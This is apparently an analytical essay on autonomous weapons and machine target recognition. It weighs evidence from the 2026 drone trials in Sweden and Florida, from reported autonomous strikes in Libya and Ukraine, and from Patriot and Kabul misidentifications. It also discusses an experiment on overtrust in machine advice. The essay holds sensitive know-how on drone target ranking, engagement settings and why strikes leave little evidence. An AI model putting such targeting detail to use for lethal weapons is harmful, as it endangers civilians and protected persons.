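The easiest case is a large painted emblem. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector marking the Red Cross signs on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It also proposes that software recognise basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are *hors de combat*, and calls the range of problems "easy to difficult, but not impossible". The hospital picture supports the easy end of that range. It shows clear markings in one place and can't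 establish how often the detector would miss a cross that was dusty, folded or half in shadow.

An emblem detector is most useful for ruling out targets. Detecting a red cross on a truck is a strong reason not to attack it, and if the detection is wrong, the drone misses one target. Failing to detect an emblem is very little evidence that an attack would be lawful. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most people whom the law protects don't carry one. A weapon would have to recognise these people from their situation, for example because they were wounded, unarmed or surrendering, and distinguish them from soldiers lying in wait.

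That distinction is very hard to make from one picture. A man lying still in long grass may be dead, wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle. Video helps, since a wounded man may crawl or a friend may drag him away, but the drone would have to watch for some time, and a cheap one-way drone has little time to spare. Raised hands are probably the best gesture to test, because volunteers could raise theirs in different clothing, at different distances and angles, and researchers could count the misses. Such a test would still leave out soldiers who surrender by dropping a weapon and walking slowly, or who are too hurt to raise their arms.

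Deception makes all of this less certain. Armies have long hidden equipment and built dummies, and the better an army knows which features a classifier relies on, the more reason it has to hide or fake them. Researchers usually test on objects that nobody was trying to disguise, so their results are likely to overstate how well a weapon would perform against a competent enemy. Deception also puts protected people at risk, because if soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender, developers and commanders will be tempted to make the drone ignore signs of surrender.

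### Two trials in January 2026

Laboratory studies test recognition on stored images. In January 2026, two companies demonstrated complete systems with live weapons, one in Sweden and one in Florida. Only the Swedish drone chose its own target, though both demonstrations got attention as steps towards autonomous attack.

The Swedish trial took place at a test range in Karlskoga. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an article by Scaleout, which supplied the software, describes snow, heavy fog and a temperature of −18 °C. The drone was to recognise three types of target: a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. It estimated the position of each object it detected, ranked the objects and flew towards the highest-ranked one. When it lost sight of that object, it kept heading for the object's last known position. Scaleout reports that the position estimates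 settled to within one or two metres of the true location.

*Без втручання людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises a TechRadar report on the strike. The drone detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives. People had defined the mission and its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but never had to take over. The headline of the original report, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

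The two accounts give the drone different names, and an armoured engineering vehicle isn't one of Scaleout's three types. The vehicle may have stood in for a launcher or a radar, or the accounts may describe different flights. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems Bofors' press release on the three-day event didn't mention the hit.

InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout the exercise, although Scaleout's article opens with a drone that has no network connection. The trial therefore showed that the drone could do without its pilot's help, but not what it does when jamming makes that help impossible. Before closing in, the drone had to detect its target again with a confidence score above a threshold that Scaleout doesn't publish.

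The ranking is itself a setting. Scaleout describes a weighted formula that uses an object's type, how often the drone has seen it and how confident the identification is, and says that users can change the criteria for each mission. Suppose a formula multiplies an object's value by the confidence score. A launcher worth 10 points with a score of 0.5 gets 5, and a command vehicle worth 5 points with a score of 0.9 gets 4.5. The drone chooses the launcher, although that identification is much less certain. Unless a separate threshold rules out weak identifications, whoever sets the values also decides how uncertain an identification the drone will act on.

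Scaleout says the fog "challenged" its detection software, but it gives no figures for missed targets or false positives. Neither account mentions civilian vehicles, friendly vehicles or people in the drone's view. The trial showed that a small drone can find and rank military vehicles in bad weather and reach one of them, but it didn't test whether the drone would avoid a civilian vehicle such as a snowplough.

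The human operator had a larger role in a test in Florida. Auterion (2026), an American and German software company, announced that a single operator had commanded three strike drones that destroyed three separate targets at the same time. The demonstration took place at Camp Blanding on 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. The software handled navigation, kept the drones in formation, prevented collisions, and steered all three on their final approach, which is called terminal guidance.

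Auterion doesn't describe the targets, although the warheads were a type designed to pierce heavy armour. It calls the environment "contested" and "operationally realistic" but doesn't mention jamming, the weather or the distance. Auterion writes that service members observed the strike, but according to a copy of the announcement in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), they conducted it, so the military's role is uncertain. The release doesn't mention recognition errors, or civilian or friendly vehicles near the targets. It also doesn't report how long the operator had to look at each target before authorising the attack, which would help show whether one person can judge three strikes as carefully as one.

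The company says the test "validated" the ratio of one operator to several targets. Three hits in three attempts are encouraging, but drones that miss half the time would produce the same result in one of eight such demonstrations.

Testing whether a drone spares civilians takes many encounters, because the mistakes should be rare. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 1 percent of the civilian vehicles it meets. The chance that it makes no such mistake in ten encounters is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so a clean record over ten vehicles is almost no evidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. The chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until the drone has had 299 encounters. These must be separate encounters, since 299 frames of the same parked car count for little more than one. Testers would also need to include the civilian vehicles that look most like the targets, because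 a drone that ignores 299 small white cars may still attack an armoured ambulance.

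## Combat reports of drones that chose their own targets

The people who ran the trials at Karlskoga and Camp Blanding could see what their drones hit, but a drone that chooses its own target in combat often flies where nobody can watch it. The three best-known reports of attacks by such drones come from Libya in 2020 and from Ukraine in 2024 and 2026. The evidence ranges from two paragraphs in a UN report to a recovered computer with readable targeting code, though headlines presented each attack as a first.

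### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had attacked the capital, Tripoli, a year earlier. Turkey supplied the government with weapons and military advisers. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops then came under attack from armed drones "or" from "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions as examples. The maker of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, advertised an autonomous mode but later insisted that an operator has to press a button before it attacks.

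The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. This doesn't establish that the link was off during any particular attack, and a drone with terminal guidance also doesn't need a link once an operator has chosen its target. The single word "find" is the best evidence in the passage for an autonomous search. Because the earlier sentence uses "or", a reader also can't tell which convoys the autonomous weapons attacked and which ones pilots attacked with larger drones.

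*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the International Committee of the Red Cross website, reprints a June 2021 article by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent pointed out that the panel never stated outright that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's legal commentary, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), gives the same reading of the report.

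Vincent wrote, quoting the panel, that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks. But in the panel's text, those words directly follow a sentence about the Pantsir, an air-defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar, and they seem to refer to the Pantsirs. If so, the passage contains even less about human deaths than headline writers assumed.

Two of the specialists Vincent interviewed disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it sensible to say that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. McDonald also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon.

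The physical evidence is much stronger for the Kargu-2's presence in Libya than for any account of how crews used it. The panel's table of embargo violations lists Turkey as responsible for the transfer and 27 May 2020 as the date of identification, two months after the offensive began, although the drones may have arrived earlier. The table also lists a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars by itself, so the panel's phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" may cover more than quadcopters with cameras.

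The jamming that the panel describes in this passage came from the government's side and disabled Haftar's drones. The government's crews may still have had working links to the Kargu-2, in which case jamming would not have given them a reason to let it search alone.

The panel's account of the offensive gives no target types, search area, time limit or confidence threshold. Kargu-2's maker, STM, has said that its software can respond to "vehicle, person etc.", so a crew might have been able to set it to attack people. Some of the men retreating on those roads may have been wounded or trying to surrender, and the panel doesn't say whether a drone set to attack people could have distinguished them from the others.

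### Near Chasiv Yar, 2024

The next report appeared about two years after the attack it describes. On 10 June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about a New Scientist article of the same title. He was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

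By this account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode". In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins quotes Kokhanovskyy describing the mode: "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The drones then searched and attacked without a person approving any target.

Accounts differ on how the link ended. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut it themselves, while InternetUA reports that they lost contact after entering the area. Either way, no video came back. AI Directory, a news aggregator, relays Kokhanovskyy's account that people later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. InternetUA also mentions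 wrecked equipment.

The conclusion is plausible, but bodies found afterwards are weak evidence in a place where two armies were fighting. The soldiers might have died from artillery fire or an attack by a piloted drone. The published accounts don't describe a survey just before the launch, which would have shown whether the bodies were already there, or an examination of the wounds, which might have shown what caused them. They also don't explain what happened to most of the ten drones, since a drone that found nothing, crashed or dived into a bush would leave no body.

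The date of the test is also a little uncertain. InternetUA places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which fits 2023 better than mid-2024, when Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar.

The account rests solely on Kokhanovskyy's word, and he has an interest in the subject. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, Kokhanovskyy wants them changed, and the company is building a 64-drone battery that would intercept targets with human involvement only at the last step. A report that such drones work is good publicity for the company. However, he was describing something Ukraine officially doesn't do, at an event its embassy hosted, which is some reason to doubt that he made it up.

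Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that their unit uses only semi-autonomous tools and that people still pick the target and start the attack. That is consistent with Kokhanovskyy's account, which describes a one-off test by others, but it makes it risky to treat the test as a sign of normal practice.

Some later accounts dropped the uncertainty. Wilkins's headline includes the word "confirmed", and the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, calls this the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, but neither account adds a second witness. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated.

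### What "everything in this area" would mean

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the engagement zone almost entirely determined who could be killed. The software must also have had some list of target types, perhaps people and vehicles, because a camera drone without one would have no basis for selecting a soldier over a tree stump. The accounts include neither that list nor information on whether the drones had to reach a confidence threshold before diving.

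Such a setting spares friendly troops and civilians only if they stay out of the area until the last drone has exploded or run out of power. For a planned test, somebody quite likely cleared the area and warned every nearby unit, but Kokhanovskyy's published remarks don't cover this.

Even a cleared area wouldn't protect a Russian soldier who was surrendering or badly wounded. The drones would have needed a separate instruction to recognise such soldiers and not attack them, and no account of the test mentions one.

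### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

In the best-documented case, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. One exploded close to the station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

Two news sites summarised the newspaper's findings in detail, Meduza in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) and The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The findings came from Ukrainian military officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators. They had examined wreckage from the drone that killed the three people and from other drones of the same Russian model, the Molniya.

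The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none was transmitting a radio signal. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, made for civilian robotics and costing a few hundred dollars each. The data on the computer they examined wasn't encrypted, so specialists could view stored images of the terrain and read the code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

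From this, the investigators worked out that an operator had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to find a target on the final approach. The software's training reportedly covered propane tanks.

### How much the wreckage proves

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have approved the final target or called the drone off. A fibre-optic drone also flies without a radio antenna, but it trails a cable, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one. But the missing antennas don't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator's signal either.

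The stored terrain images are similarly ambiguous, because the drone may have used them only to navigate. In their November 2026 investigation, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN describe a compact Russian module that navigates by such images and fits several weapons, including the Molniya. They note that American Tomahawk missiles were already matching stored images of the ground in the 1980s. A Molniya that navigates to a city without using satellite signals may therefore be unable to pick a target there.

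The type of computer found in Zaporizhzhia makes it more likely that the drone chose its own target. Molfar and AIN explain that navigation and tracking can run on simpler hardware, while modules like this one can also detect and classify potential targets. But the same kind of module can be used for terminal guidance alone. In a report on a downed Shahed-136 attack drone, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media quotes a commentator describing machine vision based on this module as "essentially functioning as a self-guiding warhead".

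The readable code is therefore the most important evidence. If it lists types of object to attack, and the drone had no contact with a person, the software was very probably designed to pick the final target. The specialists' description of the code is public, but Meduza and The Insider don't reproduce the code, the full list of types or a confidence threshold.

It is also not entirely clear which drone the code came from. Meduza places the unencrypted computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", while The Insider first mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones and then the data on "the module". An explosion that kills three people could easily destroy a small computer, so the code could have come from another drone in the same group, which might carry the same software but have orders to attack something else.

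Ukrainian officials showed reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the hardware was its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Only the kind of computer in the two similar drones was independently confirmed, and the rest of the account depends on Ukrainian investigators.

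Those investigators had seen this design before. On 1 July, five days before the deaths, the pro-Kremlin site Life.ru relayed a complaint by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. He said a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had just attacked a Ukrainian military site. Life.ru presented the story as a success for Russian industry, but its source was Ukrainian, so the report isn't independent Russian confirmation. Ukraine has also said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

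### What went wrong at the petrol station

People, not a classifier, chose the petrol station, and an operator with a working video link could have sent a piloted drone to the same address. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that the station had a military use, and the legality of the attack depends heavily on whether it did. If it had none, the decision that endangered civilians came before any software analyzed an image.

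The recognition step may have worked as intended. If the drone found propane tanks and classified them correctly, that would count as a success in a laboratory test. The people who launched the drone would also have considered the strike a success if it had hit the tanks, although a fuel explosion at a petrol station might have killed more than three people.

The visible failure was in the drone's flight. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded nearby. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that it crashed into a wall before it could reach the tanks.

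The recognition software may have contributed to the crash. The drone may have locked on to the tanks and hit the building while steering straight at them. It may instead have locked on to something else, or not yet found a target and still been following its programmed course. The last few seconds of camera images, with the labels and scores, would show which of these happened. Without them, the evidence doesn't show that misidentification caused the three deaths.

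Some retellings merge these steps. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another AI-generated summary, states that the drone independently selected and struck the petrol station. In the accounts based on the New York Times, operators selected the station and the drone never reached its target. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone "determined targets on its own", which is accurate only for the final stage.

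The claims that this was a "first" are limited to Russia, and they don't rule out earlier cases that nobody documented. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts "believe" these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Dubow writes that it "may be" Russia's first such use.

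### Crimea and later reports

In a New York Times article of 31 July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were using Russian-occupied Crimea to test AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza, summarising the remark, added that no deaths had been reported from the systems' attacks.

Fedorov's statement carries more weight than Kokhanovskyy's in one respect, because a minister would have known about such a programme, but it is much less specific. Meduza's summary doesn't give the number of drones, the types of target, the size of the search areas or the results. The absence of reported deaths is only weak evidence that nobody died, since Russia controls the ground and can decide what to publish about its own soldiers. It would have good reason to publicise civilian deaths, so the absence of such reports is somewhat stronger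 evidence that no civilians died.

The tests seem to conflict with the rule against fully autonomous targeting, unless the government counts testing separately from regular use. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports Fedorov's forecast that systems able to attack targets independently are the next stage of military development and will eventually lead to battles between autonomous drones.

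Later reports are more about new weapons than about attacks. On 12 August, according to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same kind of Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. As with the Molniya, the hardware alone doesn't establish who or what chooses the target. Molfar and AIN concluded in their late-November investigation that Russia is deliberately moving towards weapons that search an area and attack without a person. One reason they give is that Russia lacks the communications network it would need to attack moving vehicles far behind the front by remote control.

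According to the same investigation, even a 25 percent error rate wouldn't trouble an attacker who had enough cheap drones. That figure is hypothetical, and some of the errors would presumably be harmless misses. The reasoning holds if only destroyed targets count, but using more drones increases the risk to everyone else in the area, because at the same error rate 1,000 drones make ten times as many mistakes as 100.

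### The cases side by side

| Case | Reported settings | What reportedly happened | Who says so | Physical evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Ability to attack without a data link; no target list or zone published | Drones and loitering munitions attacked convoys and retreating troops | UN Panel of Experts on Libya | Evidence that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2 | Whether any Kargu-2 chose its own target, and whether it killed anyone |
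| Near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Attack everything found in one area | Ten quadcopters attacked; a couple of soldiers died | Kokhanovskyy | Bodies and wrecked equipment seen from piloted drones | What the drones hit, and the condition of the soldiers when they died |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Fly to a chosen petrol station, then find propane tanks | One drone hit a building and killed three civilians | Ukrainian officials and specialists, through the New York Times | Computers, terrain images and code; reporters saw two other drones | What the fatal drone had recognised before it crashed |
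| Crimea, 2026 | Select targets independently; no details published | Tests took place; no reported deaths | Fedorov | None published | Almost everything, including the target types |

Kokhanovskyy's account most clearly describes machines choosing and killing people, but it has the least evidence to support it. The Zaporizhzhia investigators recovered the most evidence, and it suggests that the software had a narrower role, because people had already picked the site.

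### Why mistakes leave so little trace

When a pilot attacks over a video link, the unit on the ground can record what the pilot saw, though the recording may be blurred or later deleted. A drone without a link sends nothing back. The Small Wars Journal article on the 2024 test warns that attacks by such drones may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

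The attack also destroys the best remaining evidence, the drone's own computer. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, most of which killed nobody. The two computers that reporters photographed after the Zaporizhzhia attack survived because their drones did not explode. Investigators can learn from an unexploded drone what its makers trained it to detect, but not why another drone turned towards a particular person.

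Even with an intact computer, investigators can learn why a drone chose its target only if the computer saved the images, labels and scores from the final approach and they can read the data. Ukrainian makers already encrypt their drones' computers, and a widely read newspaper article now gives Russian engineers reasons to do the same.

The damage from a strike doesn't show how the drone picked its target. Kallenborn said of Libya that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". An army can therefore deny using an autonomous mode or boast of using one, and an outsider at the scene would find it hard to disprove either claim.

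Later reconnaissance, the method used near Chasiv Yar, catches only some mistakes. A friendly uniform or a civilian car may be recognisable from the air, but a soldier killed while surrendering looks the same as one killed while fighting.

In a hypothetical example, drones carry out 60 unobserved attacks, six of them wrongful. Two hit friendly troops, one hits civilians, and three hit soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A reconnaissance crew then checks 20 of the 60 sites at random. It recognises every friendly or civilian victim there, but not the soldiers who were surrendering or wounded. On average, the crew will find one mistake in 20 attacks, or 5 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. There is also a 29 percent chance that it will find no mistakes, because none of the three recognisable ones is among the 20 sites.

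Public cases will also tend to come from towns, even if most autonomous attacks happen in fields. The Zaporizhzhia deaths became public in detail because they happened in a city with rescue workers, photographers and people who knew the victims' names. If the same drone had killed three people on a track between two front lines, perhaps nobody could have reached the wreckage for weeks.

Usually, only the side that controls the site of a strike can collect evidence there. Ukrainian investigators could collect the drones that fell on Zaporizhzhia, but they can't inspect the sites of Ukraine's own tests in Crimea, which Russia controls.

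Before take-off, an army could save a copy of each drone's settings on the ground, where it would survive the explosion. The copy would include the target types, zone, time limit and threshold, and the name of whoever approved them. An investigator could use it to check whether "person" was on the list of targets and whether the victim was inside the zone. It wouldn't include the camera's images, and an army might refuse to hand it over. No such record is public for any of the three combat cases. For Zaporizhzhia, specialists had to work out some of the settings from a captured computer.

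## Mistaken identity in older automated weapons and in human decisions

Official inquiries have explained some older mistakes in far more detail than anyone has explained the drone attacks in Libya and Ukraine. Some of the most useful inquiries examined the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them largely by how they fly, and its crew can fire missiles at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot crews in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

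### How a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, two RAF Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

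The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. These criteria amounted to a target profile. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws the lesson that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

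The identification system should have identified the Tornado as friendly. A ground unit transmits a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The Tornado didn't reply to the encrypted signal, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery's equipment.

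The battery was operating "autonomously", which here meant without a direct connection to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, were monitoring up to 50 objects at the time. The symbol on their screen indicated a missile coming straight at them, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of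 engagement.

### The second shootdown and the base rate

Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. A December 2004 Washington Post article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries, so the involvement of a second crew had not prevented the mistake.

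*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, traced both shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. A series of tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the operators' other skills.

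American Patriot units attacked 11 objects during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 82 percent of the attacks were correct. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 missions. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 Patriot units in the area, a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft potentially millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to deaths.

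Both figures can be true because the base rate of enemy missiles was low. If Iraq had run out of missiles while the flights continued, every further attack would have been a mistake.

### What carries over to a camera drone

The Tornado inquiry's criticism of the target profile also applies to drones. Developers want a classifier that recognises vehicles in any war, but a unit needs one that separates the few types its enemy uses from everything else on a particular road. Whoever approves the settings also has to be told about known weaknesses, such as test results showing that the software confuses ambulances with armoured carriers.

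The Tornado's silence counted towards classifying it as hostile, although the cause was broken equipment. A camera's failure to detect a red cross is similarly weak evidence that none is there.

Other parts of the Patriot cases don't carry over. Radar measures how an object moves, while a camera records what it looks like, so the particular errors will differ. Military aircraft carry identification equipment, but a farmer's truck or a wounded soldier has nothing that can answer a drone's question. The Patriot crew also thought a missile was about to hit them. A drone that hesitates usually loses a target, and perhaps the drone, so there is much less reason to set it to attack quickly when the evidence is doubtful. (The missed target may still go on to kill someone.)

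The Defense Science Board's main remedy, giving operators more control over each Patriot battery, doesn't carry over either, because operators can't control a drone that has lost its link. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. For a drone, the closest equivalent is a no-strike area.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Giving people more control doesn't guarantee correct identification. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and killed all 26 people aboard, according to GAO, the auditor for the U.S. Congress. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

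The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 is more useful for judging drones because the people responsible had video and much more time. American forces were leaving Afghanistan, and a suicide bomber had attacked the airport three days earlier. A team in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the team wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a potential threat and followed his car around the city. The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours.

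The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the other nine as three of his children, aged 20, 16 and 10; his cousin Naser, aged 30; and five children aged 2 to 7.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the U.S. Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. CBS News reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time. Said called the strike "an honest mistake" and found no violation of law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes the explanation as "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" rather than any one person, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator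 finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

The full review is classified. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages from an earlier investigation that the military never completed. The public can therefore check the outcome but only part of the reasoning behind it.

Recognition software would probably have correctly labelled Ahmadi's vehicle a car, but the team misjudged the driver's intentions. Sending a drone after "a car in this district" on the same intelligence would have repeated that mistake. Longer observation may even have made things worse, because each ordinary stop could look like another part of a plot. Said, who had weeks to study the material, acknowledged in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that the team had only hours.

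The video did give the team one last chance to see the child and stop, which a drone searching alone would not have given them. Software that only pointed out people in the picture might have helped them use that chance. This is a reason to give people on a live link automatic help, which doesn't require letting the software choose the target.

### Civilians killed by piloted drones in Ukraine

Crews still steer most strike drones in Ukraine by hand, so UN casualty figures give some idea of what happens when people choose the targets. *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site Censor.net, reports UN totals of 226 civilians killed and 1,528 injured by short-range drones in 2024, and 580 killed and 3,295 injured in 2025.

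Monthly casualties from these weapons remained high in 2026. United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — March 2026* (2026) reported 66 deaths, and its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026) reported 64. July was the worst month of the war for such casualties, with 111 deaths and 710 injuries, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). The latest figures, from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026), are 68 killed and 380 injured in October, or 19 percent of all civilian casualties the mission verified that month.

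These are minimum figures. The mission can't reach occupied territory or Russia and has not been able to verify most of the casualties that Russian authorities report there. The figures also don't separate piloted drones from those that steer themselves or select their own targets, though the second group was probably a small part of the total.

The totals may include people who were near a lawful target, people a pilot mistook for soldiers, and people a pilot clearly saw were civilians and attacked anyway, so they shouldn't be read as a count of mistakes. People who fled front-line areas told the UN that they felt "hunted" while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). Danielle Bell, who heads the monitoring mission, said that drones had attacked some older people on their way to collect their pensions or while they worked in their gardens. These accounts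 suggest that some attacks were deliberate, but they can't establish what a particular pilot saw or intended.

The distinction between mistaken and deliberate attacks matters because the remedies differ. A sharper camera or a better classifier might prevent a mistaken attack, but a deliberate attack on a civilian is a matter for orders, discipline and prosecution. Counting deliberate attacks as human "error" also makes autonomous drones look better than they should in any comparison with people, because a commander who wants to terrorise a town can use a drone to do it by putting "person" on its target list.

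### When a machine gives bad advice

People who set up a drone may also rely on software, for instance to suggest a target list or a threshold. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine's recommendation contradicts it.

Each participant went through 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does.

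The robot described itself as fallible, but it did not analyse the pictures. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 people in the US, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
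| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell because the participants had been right more often than not, so the robot was wrong most of the times it disagreed with them. A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box still changed people's minds 65.1 percent of the time. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

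These results are easy to overstate. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task, which tested memory for symbols, doesn't resemble real military target identification. The participants weren't trained staff, and nobody told them during the task how often the robot was right. In the second experiment they wrongly rated it as better at the task than themselves, and it is reasonable to follow an adviser you think is better when you are unsure.

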